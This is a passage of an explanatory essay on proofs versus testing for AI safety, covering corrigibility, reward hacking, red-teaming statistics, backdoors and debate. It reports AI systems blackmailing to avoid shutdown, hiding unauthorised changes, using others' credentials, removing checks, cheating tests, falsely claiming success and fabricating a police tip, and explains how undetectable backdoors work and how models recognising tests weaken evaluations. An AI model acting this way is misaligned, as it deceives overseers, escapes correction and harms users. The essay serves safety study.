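The model checker found no attack on the corrected protocol in this small system. Lowe then proved by hand that any attack on a larger system would imply one on the small system. His proof assumes that an intruder cannot alter an encrypted message without the key, so it does not apply to some real encryption methods, which let an intruder cut a message into valid pieces. Backes, Pfitzmann and Waidner (2008) later proved the corrected protocol secure with standard encryption methods instead of an idealised one.

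### Seven false claims about Chord

Chord is a protocol for peer-to-peer networks, in which computers share data without a central server. Each computer, or node, has a number and keeps a short list of the nodes that come after it. The lowest number follows the highest, so the nodes form a ring. Nodes can join, leave or crash at any time, and the protocol should eventually repair the ring. The 2001 paper that introduced Chord was for several years the fourth most cited in computer science. It advertised the protocol's "provable correctness", and a companion paper listed seven invariants, properties that should always hold.

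Zave (2016), in *Reasoning about Identifier Spaces*, reports that none of the seven properties claimed to be invariants of the Chord protocol is one. She described the protocol in the modelling language Alloy, whose analyser tries every case up to a chosen size. The analyser found runs in which the ring broke, fell out of order or split in two, which left some nodes permanently unable to reach others. Other researchers had found bugs in programs that used Chord, but had not noticed that the protocol itself was wrong.

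One of the failures arises because the original Chord protocol started a network with a single node. Suppose this is node 48 and each node lists two successors. When nodes 37 and 62 join, each fills both places in its list with 48. If 48 then crashes, 37 and 62 have no way to find each other. Listing two successors should protect a node against one crash, but it doesn't if both entries are the same. Zave's first paper on Chord, in 2012, did not report this flaw.

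According to Zave's earlier paper *How to Make Chord Correct* (2015), checking the original claims was not difficult, but it was hard to correct the design and prove the result correct. She eventually found an invariant with two parts. Every node's list must contain at least one working node, and if each list has $r$ entries, the network must have at least $r+1$ nodes that no list skips over. Lists typically have two to five entries, so three to six such nodes are enough to protect a network of millions. *It Takes a Village* (2025) points out that this invariant looks nothing like the properties Chord's designers had claimed.

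The search showed that the old claims were false, and working on a general proof led Zave to the simpler invariant. She kept both methods for the corrected version. Her hand proof covers networks of any size. The Alloy check covers only networks of up to nine nodes, but it guards against mistakes in the proof.

Critics told Zave that the flaws were either so obvious that every programmer would fix them or too unlikely to matter. She replies that some published code still contains them and that people have reported that Chord programs are unreliable. Her reply answers the first criticism better than the second, because she does not trace any particular breakdown to these flaws.

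### A 35-step bug at Amazon

Zave's work persuaded Chris Newcombe, an engineer at Amazon Web Services, to try formal methods. He chose TLA+, a specification language designed by Leslie Lamport. *How Amazon Web Services Uses Formal Methods* (2015) is especially useful evidence because it records what the engineers had already tried.

Formal analysis found a flaw in the design of DynamoDB, a database that Amazon launched in January 2012, that could lose data after a certain sequence of crashes and recoveries. DynamoDB keeps copies of customers' data in several data centres. Its designer, Tim Rath, had tested the code on a simulated network that lost, repeated and reordered messages, and Amazon had run it under heavy load for long periods. Rath had also written detailed informal proofs, which exposed several bugs in early designs. He then spent a couple of weeks learning TLA+ and specifying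 the design in it. A model checker running on ten machines found the data-loss flaw, and the shortest run that showed it had 35 steps.

A rough calculation shows why tests could miss the flaw. If each of the 35 steps could go only two ways, there would be $2^{35}$, or about 34 billion, possible runs, and a random test would have a one in 34 billion chance of following any particular one. A model checker doesn't have to follow every run, because many runs lead to the same state and it needs to examine each state only once. But customers can run into events this rare. Amazon's storage service S3 was regularly handling 1.1 million requests a second at the time, and at that rate something that happens once in 34 billion requests happens about every nine hours.

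Rath is convinced that more testing would not have found the bug, though that is only his opinion. Another Amazon case allows a direct comparison. Several reviews missed a bug in one algorithm, and it came to light only after months of testing. An engineer then took two weeks to learn TLA+ and write a specification, and the model checker found the bug in seconds. It helped that he already knew about the bug, but the model checker also showed that the team's fix, which colleagues had already reviewed, did not work. A stronger fix passed the check.

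*Use of Formal Methods at Amazon Web Services* (Newcombe, Rath and colleagues, 2014) lists results for six components, with specifications of 102 to 939 lines. The model checker found ten bugs in five of the designs, and more in proposed fixes and improvements. It missed a liveness bug in the sixth, meaning that the system could fail to do something it must eventually do, such as answer a request. The engineers had not set it to check for this. Amazon employees who had promoted the method inside the company wrote the paper, and they do not report how many bugs the same effort would have found by other means.

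Amazon's engineers acknowledge two other limits. They do not know whether the code matches the verified design, though Amazon later tested the code for Cedar, its language for access rules, against a proved model. They also had no way to predict certain slowdowns. For example, if a server pauses briefly, its customers' computers might resend their requests, and the extra load slows the server further until the service becomes unusable, even though no single step is a mistake.

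### When a proof will not go through

Lowe, Zave and Amazon relied on automated searches that produced a failing run. A failed proof attempt can also point to a flaw, though less clearly. *An equidistribution conjecture for quotient-closed and submodule-closed subcategories* (2026) is a mathematics paper whose author asked GPT-5.6 Sol to rewrite nearly all of it in Lean. The model worked for eight days without a break, and on the second day it found gaps in the arguments for two cases that several separate AI reviews had missed.

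Lean did not reveal every flaw, however. After the eight days, the author checked the Lean version against the paper and found that parts of the main theorem relied on extra assumptions that the paper neither stated nor proved. The proofs were valid but proved less than the author had claimed, and removing the assumptions took further work. *Lean Atlas* (2026) mentions a similar discovery in physics, where Tooby-Smith found an error in a widely cited paper while formalising it in Lean.

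A proof can fail because the claim is false, because the formal model is wrong, or because nobody has found the right argument yet. *AI4SLT* (2026), a project that formalised parts of learning theory, describes three false statements that an AI agent had repeatedly judged correct. When the agent could not prove them, it proposed bigger and bigger rewrites. A person eventually constructed counterexamples. The paper recommends rechecking the statement whenever a proof keeps failing.

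*The End of Consensus Research?* (2026) describes an AI system for designing protocols that keep several computers in agreement. A stuck proof alone does not show that a protocol has a bug, so when a proof gets stuck, the system may look for a run that violates the property being proved.

These projects show that an AI system can now formalise a research paper in about a week, which makes it more practical to try formalising a safety proposal. None of the projects was about an AI safety method.

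### A shutdown button

Suppose an AI system has a goal and its programmers have a button that tells it to shut down. For almost any goal, the system will achieve more if it keeps running, so it has a reason to stop them from pressing the button. Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, proposed making the system indifferent to such interventions. His example was an AI guarded by someone with a finger on a detonator.

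In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein, Armstrong and colleagues (2015) wrote a version of this idea as an equation and derived its consequences. In their model, the agent takes an action $a$, sees whether the programmers have pressed the shutdown button, and then acts again. It always chooses the action with the highest expected utility, where utility is a number that measures how well things have gone for the agent. Its normal utility function is $U_N$, and a second one, $U_S$, rewards shutting down.

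The simplest design uses $U_N$ if nobody presses the button and $U_S$ if somebody does. Soares and colleagues proved that this goes wrong in two ways. If the reward for shutting down is too small, the agent will give up some reward to keep people from pressing the button. If it is too large, the agent will give up some reward to get them to press it, perhaps by doing something alarming.

Utility indifference adds a compensation payment when the button is pressed:

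$$f(a) = \mathbb{E}[U_N \mid \text{not pressed}; a] - \mathbb{E}[U_S \mid \text{pressed}; a].$$

After a press, the agent gets $U_S + f(a)$. On average, the second term of $f(a)$ cancels $U_S$, which leaves exactly what the agent would have expected if nobody had pressed the button. Both cases are now worth the same, so the total is

$$\mathbb{E}[U; a] = \mathbb{E}[U_N \mid \text{not pressed}; a].$$

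The agent will no longer give up any $U_N$ just to change the probability of a button press. It also shuts down after a press, because by then the compensation is fixed and only $U_S$ depends on what it does next. A tester who pressed the button, or who offered the agent a way to block the press that reduced $U_N$, would probably be satisfied.

But the last equation also shows two failures. Before anyone presses the button, the agent ignores $U_S$, so it has no reason to preserve its ability to shut down. Suppose it is writing software for heavy machinery, and leaving out the code that obeys the shutdown button would gain it 0.01 units of $U_N$ but reduce $U_S$ by a million units if someone pressed the button. The compensation would rise by a million to cover the loss, plus 0.01 to match the gain in $U_N$, so the agent would leave out the code.

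In the other failure, the agent gets 10 units if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails, so watching the toss is worth 5. It could instead build a small arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. With the arm in place, the button stays unpressed only if the coin has landed heads, so the expected value given no press is 10. The agent therefore builds the arm, even though the arm doesn't affect the coin. In a more realistic setting, an agent that could not reach its own button might commit to doing something destructive after bad news, so that people would press the button.

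Here the completed proof exposed the flaws. The same equation that shows the agent won't give anything up to influence the button also shows what else it will do. Writing out the five requirements helped too, because one of them was that any new agents the system builds must also obey shutdown commands. Without that requirement, the machinery example would not have counted as a failure. *Utility indifference*, a LessWrong page, suggests a simple warning sign that a reader could have spotted in the formula: the compensation contains a utility function with a minus sign in front of it.

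Soares and colleagues call this a toy model. They think a different way of reasoning about hypothetical cases might fix the coin problem, but they think the machinery problem is harder. They also took $U_S$ as given, although it would be difficult to specify. For example, if an AI system is halfway through putting up a building when someone presses the button, stopping every machine at once could endanger the people nearby.

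### When can a simplified reward be exploited?

Reinforcement learning trains a system by giving it rewards. Designers can rarely write down everything they want, so they use a proxy, a simpler reward that should lead to the behaviour they want. In one well-known case of what researchers call reward hacking, a system playing a boat-racing game went round in circles collecting bonus items instead of finishing the race.

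Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked when it could never happen. A policy $\pi$ is a rule for choosing actions, and $J(\pi)$ is the total reward it earns on average. They call a proxy hackable if there are two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ such that

$$J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi') > J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi) \quad\text{but}\quad J_{\text{true}}(\pi') < J_{\text{true}}(\pi).$$

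In other words, a change that looks like an improvement under the proxy can make things worse.

One example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth one point to its owner. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because cleaning just the attic scores 1 and cleaning just the other two rooms scores 0, although the owner would prefer two clean rooms to one. A proxy that counts both the attic and the bedroom is unhackable. Any plan that scores higher on this proxy gains at least one point from those two rooms and loses at most one for the kitchen, so the owner is never worse off.

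The same proxy becomes hackable if the robot can act at random. Suppose it cleans the kitchen every day and the attic one day in ten, at random. Its average proxy score is 0.1 and its average true score is 1.1. If it switches to cleaning only the attic every day, the proxy score rises to 1 but the true score falls to 1.

A proxy reward is hackable if some change in policy can raise it while lowering the true reward. Skalse and colleagues proved that if a system can choose from all policies, including random ones, the only unhackable proxies are those that rank every policy exactly as the true reward does and those that give every policy the same score. A policy's total reward is a sum of how often it takes each action in each situation, weighted by the reward for doing so. If two sets of weights rank policies differently, and neither gives every policy the same score, some small change in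 behaviour will raise one total and lower the other. A system that can adjust its behaviour in every direction can make that change. The result still holds when only nearly optimal policies are considered, because the system can still make small adjustments in every direction.

If the system has only a finite list of policies, such as the eight ways to clean some or none of three rooms, there is always an unhackable proxy that neither ranks the policies exactly as the true reward does nor scores them all equally. The theorem does not guarantee that this proxy will be simple or easy to find.

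Experiments had revealed reward hacking before the theorem was proved. Skalse and colleagues cite a study that trained systems on hand-made proxies and found hacking in five of nine settings. That result left open whether designers could avoid the problem by choosing proxies more carefully. The proof shows that, under this definition, a careful choice is not enough unless something also limits the policies or the training. The definition itself was a large part of the contribution, because nobody could prove a proxy safe or unsafe until someone had said exactly what that meant.

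The definition is also very strict, as the paper that proposed it acknowledges. A hackable proxy might never cause trouble, since training may never reach the policies where it disagrees with the true reward. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) uses a looser definition, based on a policy such as typical human driving, under which the proxy and the true reward are correlated. Hacking then means that training on the proxy gives a worse result than this base policy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves that its repaired rewards are not hackable in this looser sense, so the choice of definition can determine whether a proof of safety is possible.

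### Do these results carry over to trained models?

All of these analyses used small formal descriptions. Lowe's model had two honest users, Zave's had at most nine nodes, and Amazon's longest specification was under a thousand lines. A language model, by contrast, has billions of weights and no short description of what it does.

Formal analysis was possible even for large systems such as DynamoDB, which runs across several data centres, because people had written the systems' rules and could state them briefly. The flaws also tended to appear in small cases. When Zave allowed each node two successors and raised the number of nodes from five to six, she found many new counterexamples to her draft models of Chord. Using seven or more nodes produced no new ones. A six-node network is a real Chord network, so the failures found there are real too. Nothing similar is known for neural networks,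 where a large model can have flaws that a small one lacks.

Formal analysis of this kind is therefore better suited to the rules around a model than to the model itself. An oversight protocol, for example, specifies who sees which message, what earns a reward and when a person takes over. Those rules can contain a mistake like the one in the Needham-Schroeder protocol, and a model checker could search for it.

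The impossibility result of Skalse and colleagues depends on policies that can vary continuously and does not hold when there are only a few fixed ones, so the objection that trained models are continuous rather than discrete is weaker. The result's assumption of a finite number of situations and actions is a more serious simplification.

A harder problem is that theorems about AI agents often describe ideal ones. Lowe's attack works on real computers because they follow the Needham-Schroeder protocol as written. But the agent that builds an arm to press its own button is a perfect maximiser of expected utility, and a trained model may not be. The proof is enough to reject utility indifference as a general guarantee, but only an experiment could show whether a particular model would build the arm. Theorems about debate have the same limitation.

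Amazon's experience with slowdowns also supports the sceptics. Its engineers could write down every rule of their systems but still could not predict behaviour that arose from many correct steps together. Similarly, a jailbroken model computes exactly what its weights specify, so a model checker has no faulty step to find unless someone can first define which answers are harmful.

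## How much does it show when red-teaming finds nothing?

Nobody can write down exactly which of a chatbot's answers would be harmful, so developers mostly rely on testing. Suppose a team sends a model thousands of requests and it handles them all well. Statisticians can say how much this shows, as long as the tests resemble real use and the testers can recognise a failure, but with AI systems both conditions often fail.

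### The rule of three

Suppose testers run a model $n$ times, and each run independently has the same unknown chance $p$ of a failure. The chance that every run is clean is $(1-p)^n$. To find an upper limit for $p$, statisticians ask how large it could be before a clean result became surprising, which usually means a chance of less than 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \;\Rightarrow\; p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

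The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3, and statisticians call the result the rule of three. After 3,000 clean runs, the upper limit on the failure rate is one in 1,000. If people use the model a million times a day, it could fail 1,000 times a day without making the test results surprising. The true rate may be much lower, or zero, but the tests alone cannot show that.

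Failures are much more informative than clean runs. Exame's *IAs ameaçaram humanos e sabotaram tarefas em testes; entenda os casos* (2026), an article in a Brazilian magazine, describes a simulated research task in which Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro made unauthorised changes in 19 of 20 runs and hid 11 of them. Those results are enough to establish a serious problem in that scenario, but if all 20 runs had been clean, the failure rate could still have been as high as 14%. The researchers warned that 20 runs per model were too few for a general safety ranking.

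The runs also have to be independent. If a team gets its 3,000 runs by repeating 30 prompts 100 times each, and the model's behaviour depends almost entirely on the prompt, the team has effectively done only 30 trials, and the limit is about 10% rather than 0.1%.

### One failure in 100 million hours

Safety-critical systems need much lower failure rates. *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (Sifakis, 2026) puts the target at about $10^{-8}$ failures per hour and says AI components cannot currently meet it. By the rule of three, showing such a rate would take 300 million hours without a failure. That is about 34,000 years for one system, or 34 years for a thousand running at once.

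Ricky Butler and George Finelli made this argument about aircraft software in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) and considered two ways around it. The first is to extrapolate from how quickly failures become rarer as programmers fix bugs, but at such low failure rates this needs about as much testing as before. The second is to run several separately written programs side by side. If two programs each fail on one input in 10,000, and their failures are independent, they fail together on only one in 100 million. But programmers working separately often make mistakes on the same difficult inputs, and showing that two programs almost never fail together takes as much testing as showing that one program almost never fails.

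Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion by a different route in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993). Suppose someone starts with no opinion about a program's failure rate and treats every rate as equally plausible. After $t$ hours without a failure, the chance of another $s$ hours without one is

$$\frac{t}{t+s}.$$

When $s = t$, this is one half. A program that has run for a year without failing therefore has only an even chance of getting through another year. Someone who already had good reasons to trust the program can be more confident, but the extra confidence comes from those reasons, not from the test.

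Sheer numbers are less of an obstacle for AI developers. A popular chatbot has three million conversations in a few days, enough for a limit of one failure in a million. The harder part is finding the failures among them. If reviewers notice only a fraction $d$ of failures, the chance that they report none is $(1-dp)^n$, and the limit rises to

$$p \approx \frac{3}{d\,n}.$$

Reviewers who notice one failure in ten need ten times as many clean runs for the same assurance.

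Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) shows how a large search can miss an incident. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had gained access to real outside systems in three incidents during cybersecurity tests. It had scanned about 141,000 transcripts of tests in which it thought a model might have had internet access. But the AI agent that helped find these transcripts had overlooked a set containing a fourth incident. Anthropic came across that set in August while gathering material for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems.

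Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts it flagged. The search found the same four incidents and no others as serious. A model without internet access had no chance to break into anything, so dividing 3 by all 481 million transcripts would give a misleadingly low limit of about one in 160 million. Finding all four known incidents again is better evidence. A search that caught fewer than 47% of incidents would have had less than a 5% chance of catching all four. However, the searchers already knew what those four looked like, and an unfamiliar kind of incident might be harder to spot.

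### When real use differs from the tests

Suppose a team finds no failures in 3,000 runs, but the model used software tools in only three of them, compared with 10% of real use. Three clean runs are compatible with a failure rate of up to 63%. At a million uses a day, 100,000 would involve tools, and up to 63,000 of those could fail, even though the team's overall upper limit was one failure in 1,000 uses.

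Something like this happened with Claude 4, which Anthropic released in 2025. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026) reports that nearly all of Claude 4's training in avoiding harm consisted of conversations without tools. This had been enough for earlier models, which people mainly used for chatting. But when researchers gave Claude 4 tools and put it in fictional dilemmas, it sometimes tried to blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. Seemingly irrelevant details also affected its behavior. In one scenario, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more often when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude.

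Developers can make tests more realistic by basing them on real use. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes taking past conversations, removing identifying details and having different models continue them. For tasks that involve tools, another language model imitates the tools' responses. This is a sensible way to cover ordinary use, but it cannot cover uses people have not thought of yet.

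A test also needs a standard for what counts as a failure, and that standard can be wrong. Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* gives Anthropic's example of a test that counts refusals. A model that refuses every question about suicide gets an excellent score, even though it directs no one in danger towards help. A specification has the same flaw if a program can meet it by rejecting everything. Anthropic also warns that single-message tests miss harm that develops over a longer conversation.

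### A backdoor that no efficient test can find

The rule of three is no help against an attacker, who can pick the one input in a billion that makes a model fail. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves how serious this can be. In its example, a bank pays a firm to train a model that approves or rejects loans. The bank tests the model on applications it has set aside and finds it accurate. But the firm has planted a backdoor and can sell customers tiny changes to their applications, such as a different last digit in the loan amount, that guarantee approval.

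Let $h$ be an honestly trained classifier that answers $+1$ or $-1$. The dishonest trainer produces a different classifier $\tilde h$ and a secret key. Anyone with the key can change any input $x$ into a very similar $x'$ for which

$$\tilde h(x') = -\tilde h(x).$$

The backdoor is undetectable if every efficient test $D$ gives almost exactly the same results on both classifiers:

$$\big|\Pr[D(\tilde h)=1] - \Pr[D(h)=1]\big| \approx 0.$$

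"Efficient" means that the test's running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem.

One of their theorems assumes only that one-way functions exist. These functions are easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse, and most of modern cryptography depends on them. If they exist, a dishonest trainer can add a backdoor to a classifier from any training procedure, and nobody can detect it efficiently by trying inputs. The model behaves normally unless part of the input is a valid digital signature, which anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. Without the key, no efficient method can find even one input on which the altered model and the original give different answers. However, someone who could read the model's weights might notice the part that checks signatures.

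A stronger theorem covers testers who have all the weights and the training data. It applies to simple neural networks with one hidden layer, whose first set of weights is random. The trainer follows the agreed procedure exactly but tampers with the random numbers. The theorem rests on the assumption that certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions, are hard to solve. The security of ML-KEM depends on similar problems being hard. If this assumption holds, no efficient test can tell the tampered network from an honestly trained one.

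These theorems are consistent with the rule of three. Inputs that trigger the backdoor are so rare in ordinary data that the bank correctly estimates the model's accuracy on ordinary applications. The bank would be wrong to assume that dishonest customers submit ordinary applications.

The danger comes from a dishonest trainer, and the theorems give no reason to think honest training produces such backdoors by accident. The stronger theorem also does not cover today's language models. An attacker who can only insert bad examples into the training data is probably weaker. Goldwasser and colleagues think statistical checks would usually expose such tampering, and *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026) also distinguishes backdoors made this way from cryptographic ones.

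A bank may be able to prevent a backdoor even if it cannot detect one. It could require a mathematical proof that the firm followed the agreed training procedure and that the random numbers it used were really random. This would cost much more than ordinary training, and the bank would have to specify the procedure, which it probably can't do if it hired the firm for its expertise. The bank could also add random noise to each application before the model sees it, but this helps only if the noise is larger than the change that opens the backdoor. A little extra training might not help, because Goldwasser and colleagues show how to rebuild any network so that it behaves the same but the standard training method no longer changes it.

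### Models that recognise tests

A model may also behave differently when it can tell that it is being tested. Suppose it sometimes misbehaves in real use but never when it recognises a test. If it recognises 99% of 3,000 tests, only 30 runs are informative, and the upper limit on its failure rate rises from 0.1% to about 10%.

In a 2026 study, OpenAI found that models that often reason about what a test is for respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. For this kind of behaviour, the result was the opposite of the worry that models behave better when they know someone is watching. What a model thought the test was measuring helped to explain the gap. Models that did better in the tests also tended to do better in real use, so the tests were still useful for comparing models, but they were less reliable as estimates of how often a model would misbehave.

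Keeping tests realistic gets harder as models improve. According to OpenAI, newer models are better at spotting made-up data, inconsistent responses from simulated tools and obstacles that look designed to provoke them. A fall in the rate of misbehaviour in tests could therefore mean that the new model is safer or that it is better at recognising tests.

Models can also make the reverse mistake of treating a real environment as a test, which could lead them to do real damage. In all four incidents that Anthropic disclosed, the testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the real internet. Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real.

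### Training on the test

Developers use test failures to improve their models, but the same test is less informative afterwards. Kutasov and colleagues studied this with three fictional scenarios that tempted a model to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 did so in 22% of runs on average.

They first generated tens of thousands of similar scenarios and trained the model on about 10,000 responses in which an AI resisted the temptation. The rate fell only to 15%. It fell to about 3% when the responses also discussed the ethics of the situation, and to about 1% with nearly three times as much training data.

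Training on similar scenarios did not reduce misbehaviour in a separate set of automated audits, so someone who saw only these scores would wrongly think the problem was almost solved. Anthropic had used such training for Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model. Its blackmail rate was close to zero, but it still misbehaved much more often than later models in situations far from the training examples. Kutasov and colleagues call this kind of training risky because it makes misbehaviour harder to detect without making it much rarer overall.

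Training worked better with examples in which a user, rather than the AI, faced an ethical dilemma and asked for advice. These examples lowered the rate in the original scenarios as much as the largest set of similar scenarios had, with about one twenty-eighth of the data, and the model also did better in the audits. The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. Without a final step in which Claude rewrote each response to fit Anthropic's written principles, the rate was 19% instead of about 1%.

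The two training methods produced almost the same score on the original test, and the difference showed only in the audits. Developers therefore need to keep some tests out of training, and those tests have to be quite different from the ones used in it. This may become more important as AI systems take over more of the work. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), AI systems looked for ways to reduce ten known problems and succeeded by the available measures. The paper acknowledges that those measures are only stand-ins for behaviour in real use, and that it did not check whether the improvements would survive much further training.

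### Models too weak to show the flaw

A model can also pass a test because it is not capable enough to fail it. If a model cannot plan a complicated deception, a test for deception will find nothing, even if the model would deceive if it were able to. The result is still reassuring about that model, but not about a more capable successor.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that the company's models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment, which means pursuing aims or behaving in ways their developers did not intend. In October 2026, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes reviewed that argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training.

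They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. This is a serious criticism, because a method that would produce the same result in a dangerous situation provides no evidence of safety. Examples left out of the public version also led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

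The review has limits. It was fairly brief, and the reviewers relied entirely on the internal version of Anthropic's report rather than testing the models themselves. Anthropic could have blocked publication or removed parts of the review, but METR says Anthropic removed nothing and no conclusions changed. Anthropic's report also lists some of the same weaknesses, including that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes and that their abilities and tendencies could change suddenly as they get larger.

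### Ten studies with one shared assumption

Developers usually rely on many tests and studies. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at the British government's AI Security Institute, argues that the weaknesses of each may not cancel out. It gives the hypothetical example of ten research papers that each provide evidence that a new model is not scheming (covertly pursuing a hidden aim). If all ten depend on the same theory of how models behave, and that theory is wrong, they could all be wrong.

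Some invented numbers show how much this matters. Suppose there is a 10% chance beforehand that the model is scheming. Each study always clears an honest model and has a 50% chance of clearing a scheming one. If the studies are independent, the chance that all ten clear a scheming model is $0.5^{10}$, or about one in 1,000. After ten clean results, the chance that the model is scheming is

$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.5^{10}}{0.1 \times 0.5^{10} + 0.9} \approx 0.0001.$$

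Now suppose there is a 10% chance that the shared theory is wrong, in which case every study would clear a scheming model. The chance of ten clean results from a scheming model rises to $0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.5^{10}$, or about 0.101. The chance that the model is scheming is then about 1.1%, roughly 100 times higher than without this possibility. Another thousand studies based on the same theory would barely change that figure, but a single good study that did not depend on the theory could reduce it a great deal.

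Bowkis and colleagues expect this problem to get worse as AI agents do more of the research. Agents that share weights and training data are likely to make the same mistakes. Training also rewards them for work that human reviewers approve of, so the mistakes that remain will tend to be the ones reviewers miss. Some may be mistakes no person would make, such as naming a file "scheming_test.py", which would reveal to the model that it is being tested. Some current models already cheat or make false claims when given programming tasks that are impossible to complete. On such tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely said it had finished 29% of the time.

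Bowkis and colleagues point out that human researchers also share assumptions. For most of the 19th century, physicists believed that an invisible medium carried light, and they gave up the idea only after experiments and a better theory. Science usually corrects such mistakes because someone eventually runs into the consequences. Bowkis and colleagues fear that with a very capable AI system, those consequences could be catastrophic. That is a strong reason to be cautious about the first mistake of that size, but it applies less to today's systems, whose smaller failures give developers many chances to learn.

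Proofs can also share an assumption, and ten theorems about the same wrong model give no more assurance than one. But a proof's assumptions are usually written down, whereas a set of experiments may share one that nobody has noticed. Anthropic's report calls severe, widespread and undetected misalignment "very unlikely" based on four lines of evidence, two of which make it "unlikely" and two only "somewhat unlikely". Whether the four together justify "very unlikely" depends on how independent they are, which is hard to judge.

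### What testers find without a theory

Despite these limits, people have found almost all the known misbehaviour of trained language models by running them. A tester can find a flaw without predicting it or having a theory of why it exists.

In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant gave users code with security holes without telling them about the holes. The examples were only about programming, but when asked unrelated questions, the trained model sometimes said that AI should enslave humans, or gave dangerous advice. It did this about 20% of the time on a selected set of questions, while the original GPT-4o almost never did. The effect disappeared when the users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as a computer security class. No theorem had predicted this behavior,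 and it is hard to see how anyone could have written a specification against it beforehand.

OpenAI now gives AI agents large amounts of computing power to look for misbehaviour in its models. The agents change a task, see how the model reacts and use the result to choose the next change. They have found models using other people's passwords and access keys, removing checks that blocked their progress, and inventing records to replace lost ones without telling the user. OpenAI also found an agent that had turned off security alerts during ordinary internal use. A user had told it not to send messages on Slack, a workplace chat service, and it took this to include the alerts.

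In another case, reported by Exame, Anthropic asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to come up with example tasks on web pages and carry them out. The instructions forbade several sensitive actions but did not mention submitting forms. The model found a page about an unsolved murder, made up a tip and sent it to the police. The message went to spam and never reached the investigation. A proof that the model had followed its instructions would not have revealed the problem, which was clear from the transcript.

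Testing can also show whether a danger predicted by theory is real. Soares and colleagues reasoned in 2015 that an ideal agent with a goal has a reason to avoid being shut down. In one test scenario, Claude Opus 4, a trained model, tried to blackmail an executive in 96 of 100 runs. The researchers had deliberately left it few alternatives, so the result shows that a trained model can behave this way, but not how often it would in everyday use.

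A long record of discoveries shows that testing is good at finding failures, but it does not show how many failures testing has missed. Betley and colleagues trained a model to write insecure code only when a certain trigger appeared in the request. On unrelated questions, the model gave misaligned answers when the trigger was present and seemed normal otherwise, so a tester who did not know the trigger would have found nothing wrong.

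## What did proofs and experiments each find in AI safety via debate?

Researchers have both proved theorems about debate and tested it with people, so it allows a more direct comparison of proofs and experiments than any earlier case. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed the method in 2018. Two AI systems would argue against each other before a judge, and developers would train them on the judge's verdicts, even for questions too hard for the judge to answer alone. Proponents hope that refuting a lie is easier than defending one, so that this training makes the systems honest.

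### The theorem of 2018

Suppose a debater claims that a computation of a trillion steps ends in "yes". Nobody can check them all, but the debater can state what the computer's memory contained halfway through. If the final answer is wrong, at least one half must contain an error, and the opponent picks that half. The debater then does the same for that half, and so on. A trillion is about $2^{40}$, so after 40 rounds only one step is left, and the judge can check it.

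This works as long as the contents of the memory are short enough to write down. The theorem therefore covers PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with memory that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, however long the computation takes. If both debaters play as well as possible, a judge who can do only a modest amount of computing will reach the right answer to any problem in this class.

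*Stochastic doubly-efficient debate formalization*, a code library from Google DeepMind, notes that the theorem covers only arguments without randomness and assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power. An honest debater needs that power because it has to know what the memory contained halfway through the computation, and in general it can find out only by running the first half.

The hope was that real AI systems, despite limited computing power, would learn shortcuts for problems that would take a person an astronomical number of steps, and could then explain to the judge any part of a shortcut that the opponent disputed.

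### Debates about physics

Elizabeth Barnes and Paul Christiano tested debate with people as debaters and judges. One debater argued for the right answer to a physics problem and the other for a wrong one. The judges were paid online workers, and the first ones were often inattentive or reasoned poorly, so the researchers then accepted only people who answered all five questions in a reasoning test correctly but got at least one easy physics problem wrong. The second condition was meant to ensure that the debated problems would be too hard for them.

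In Barnes and Christiano's *Debate update*, published in 2020, they describe a series of flaws in the rules and how they repaired them.

| What went wrong | How they changed the rules |
|---|---|
| The dishonest debater avoided precise answers and steered away from weak points. | Each debater states a set of claims, and the debate continues on one disputed claim. |
| Every claim was true, but together they suggested something false. | The debaters can also dispute whether the claims support the answer. |
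| Nobody could agree on what made a claim "true". | The judge decides which of two answers is better. |
| A debater made a vague statement and later chose whichever meaning suited. | The opponent can question a copy of the debater saved when it made the statement. |
| A debater kept returning to the same question, so the debate never ended. | Choosing which claim to pursue costs a debater part of its score. |
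| A debater who claimed 99.99% certainty usually beat an honest one who said 98%. | Debaters score points for accurate probabilities instead of for winning. |
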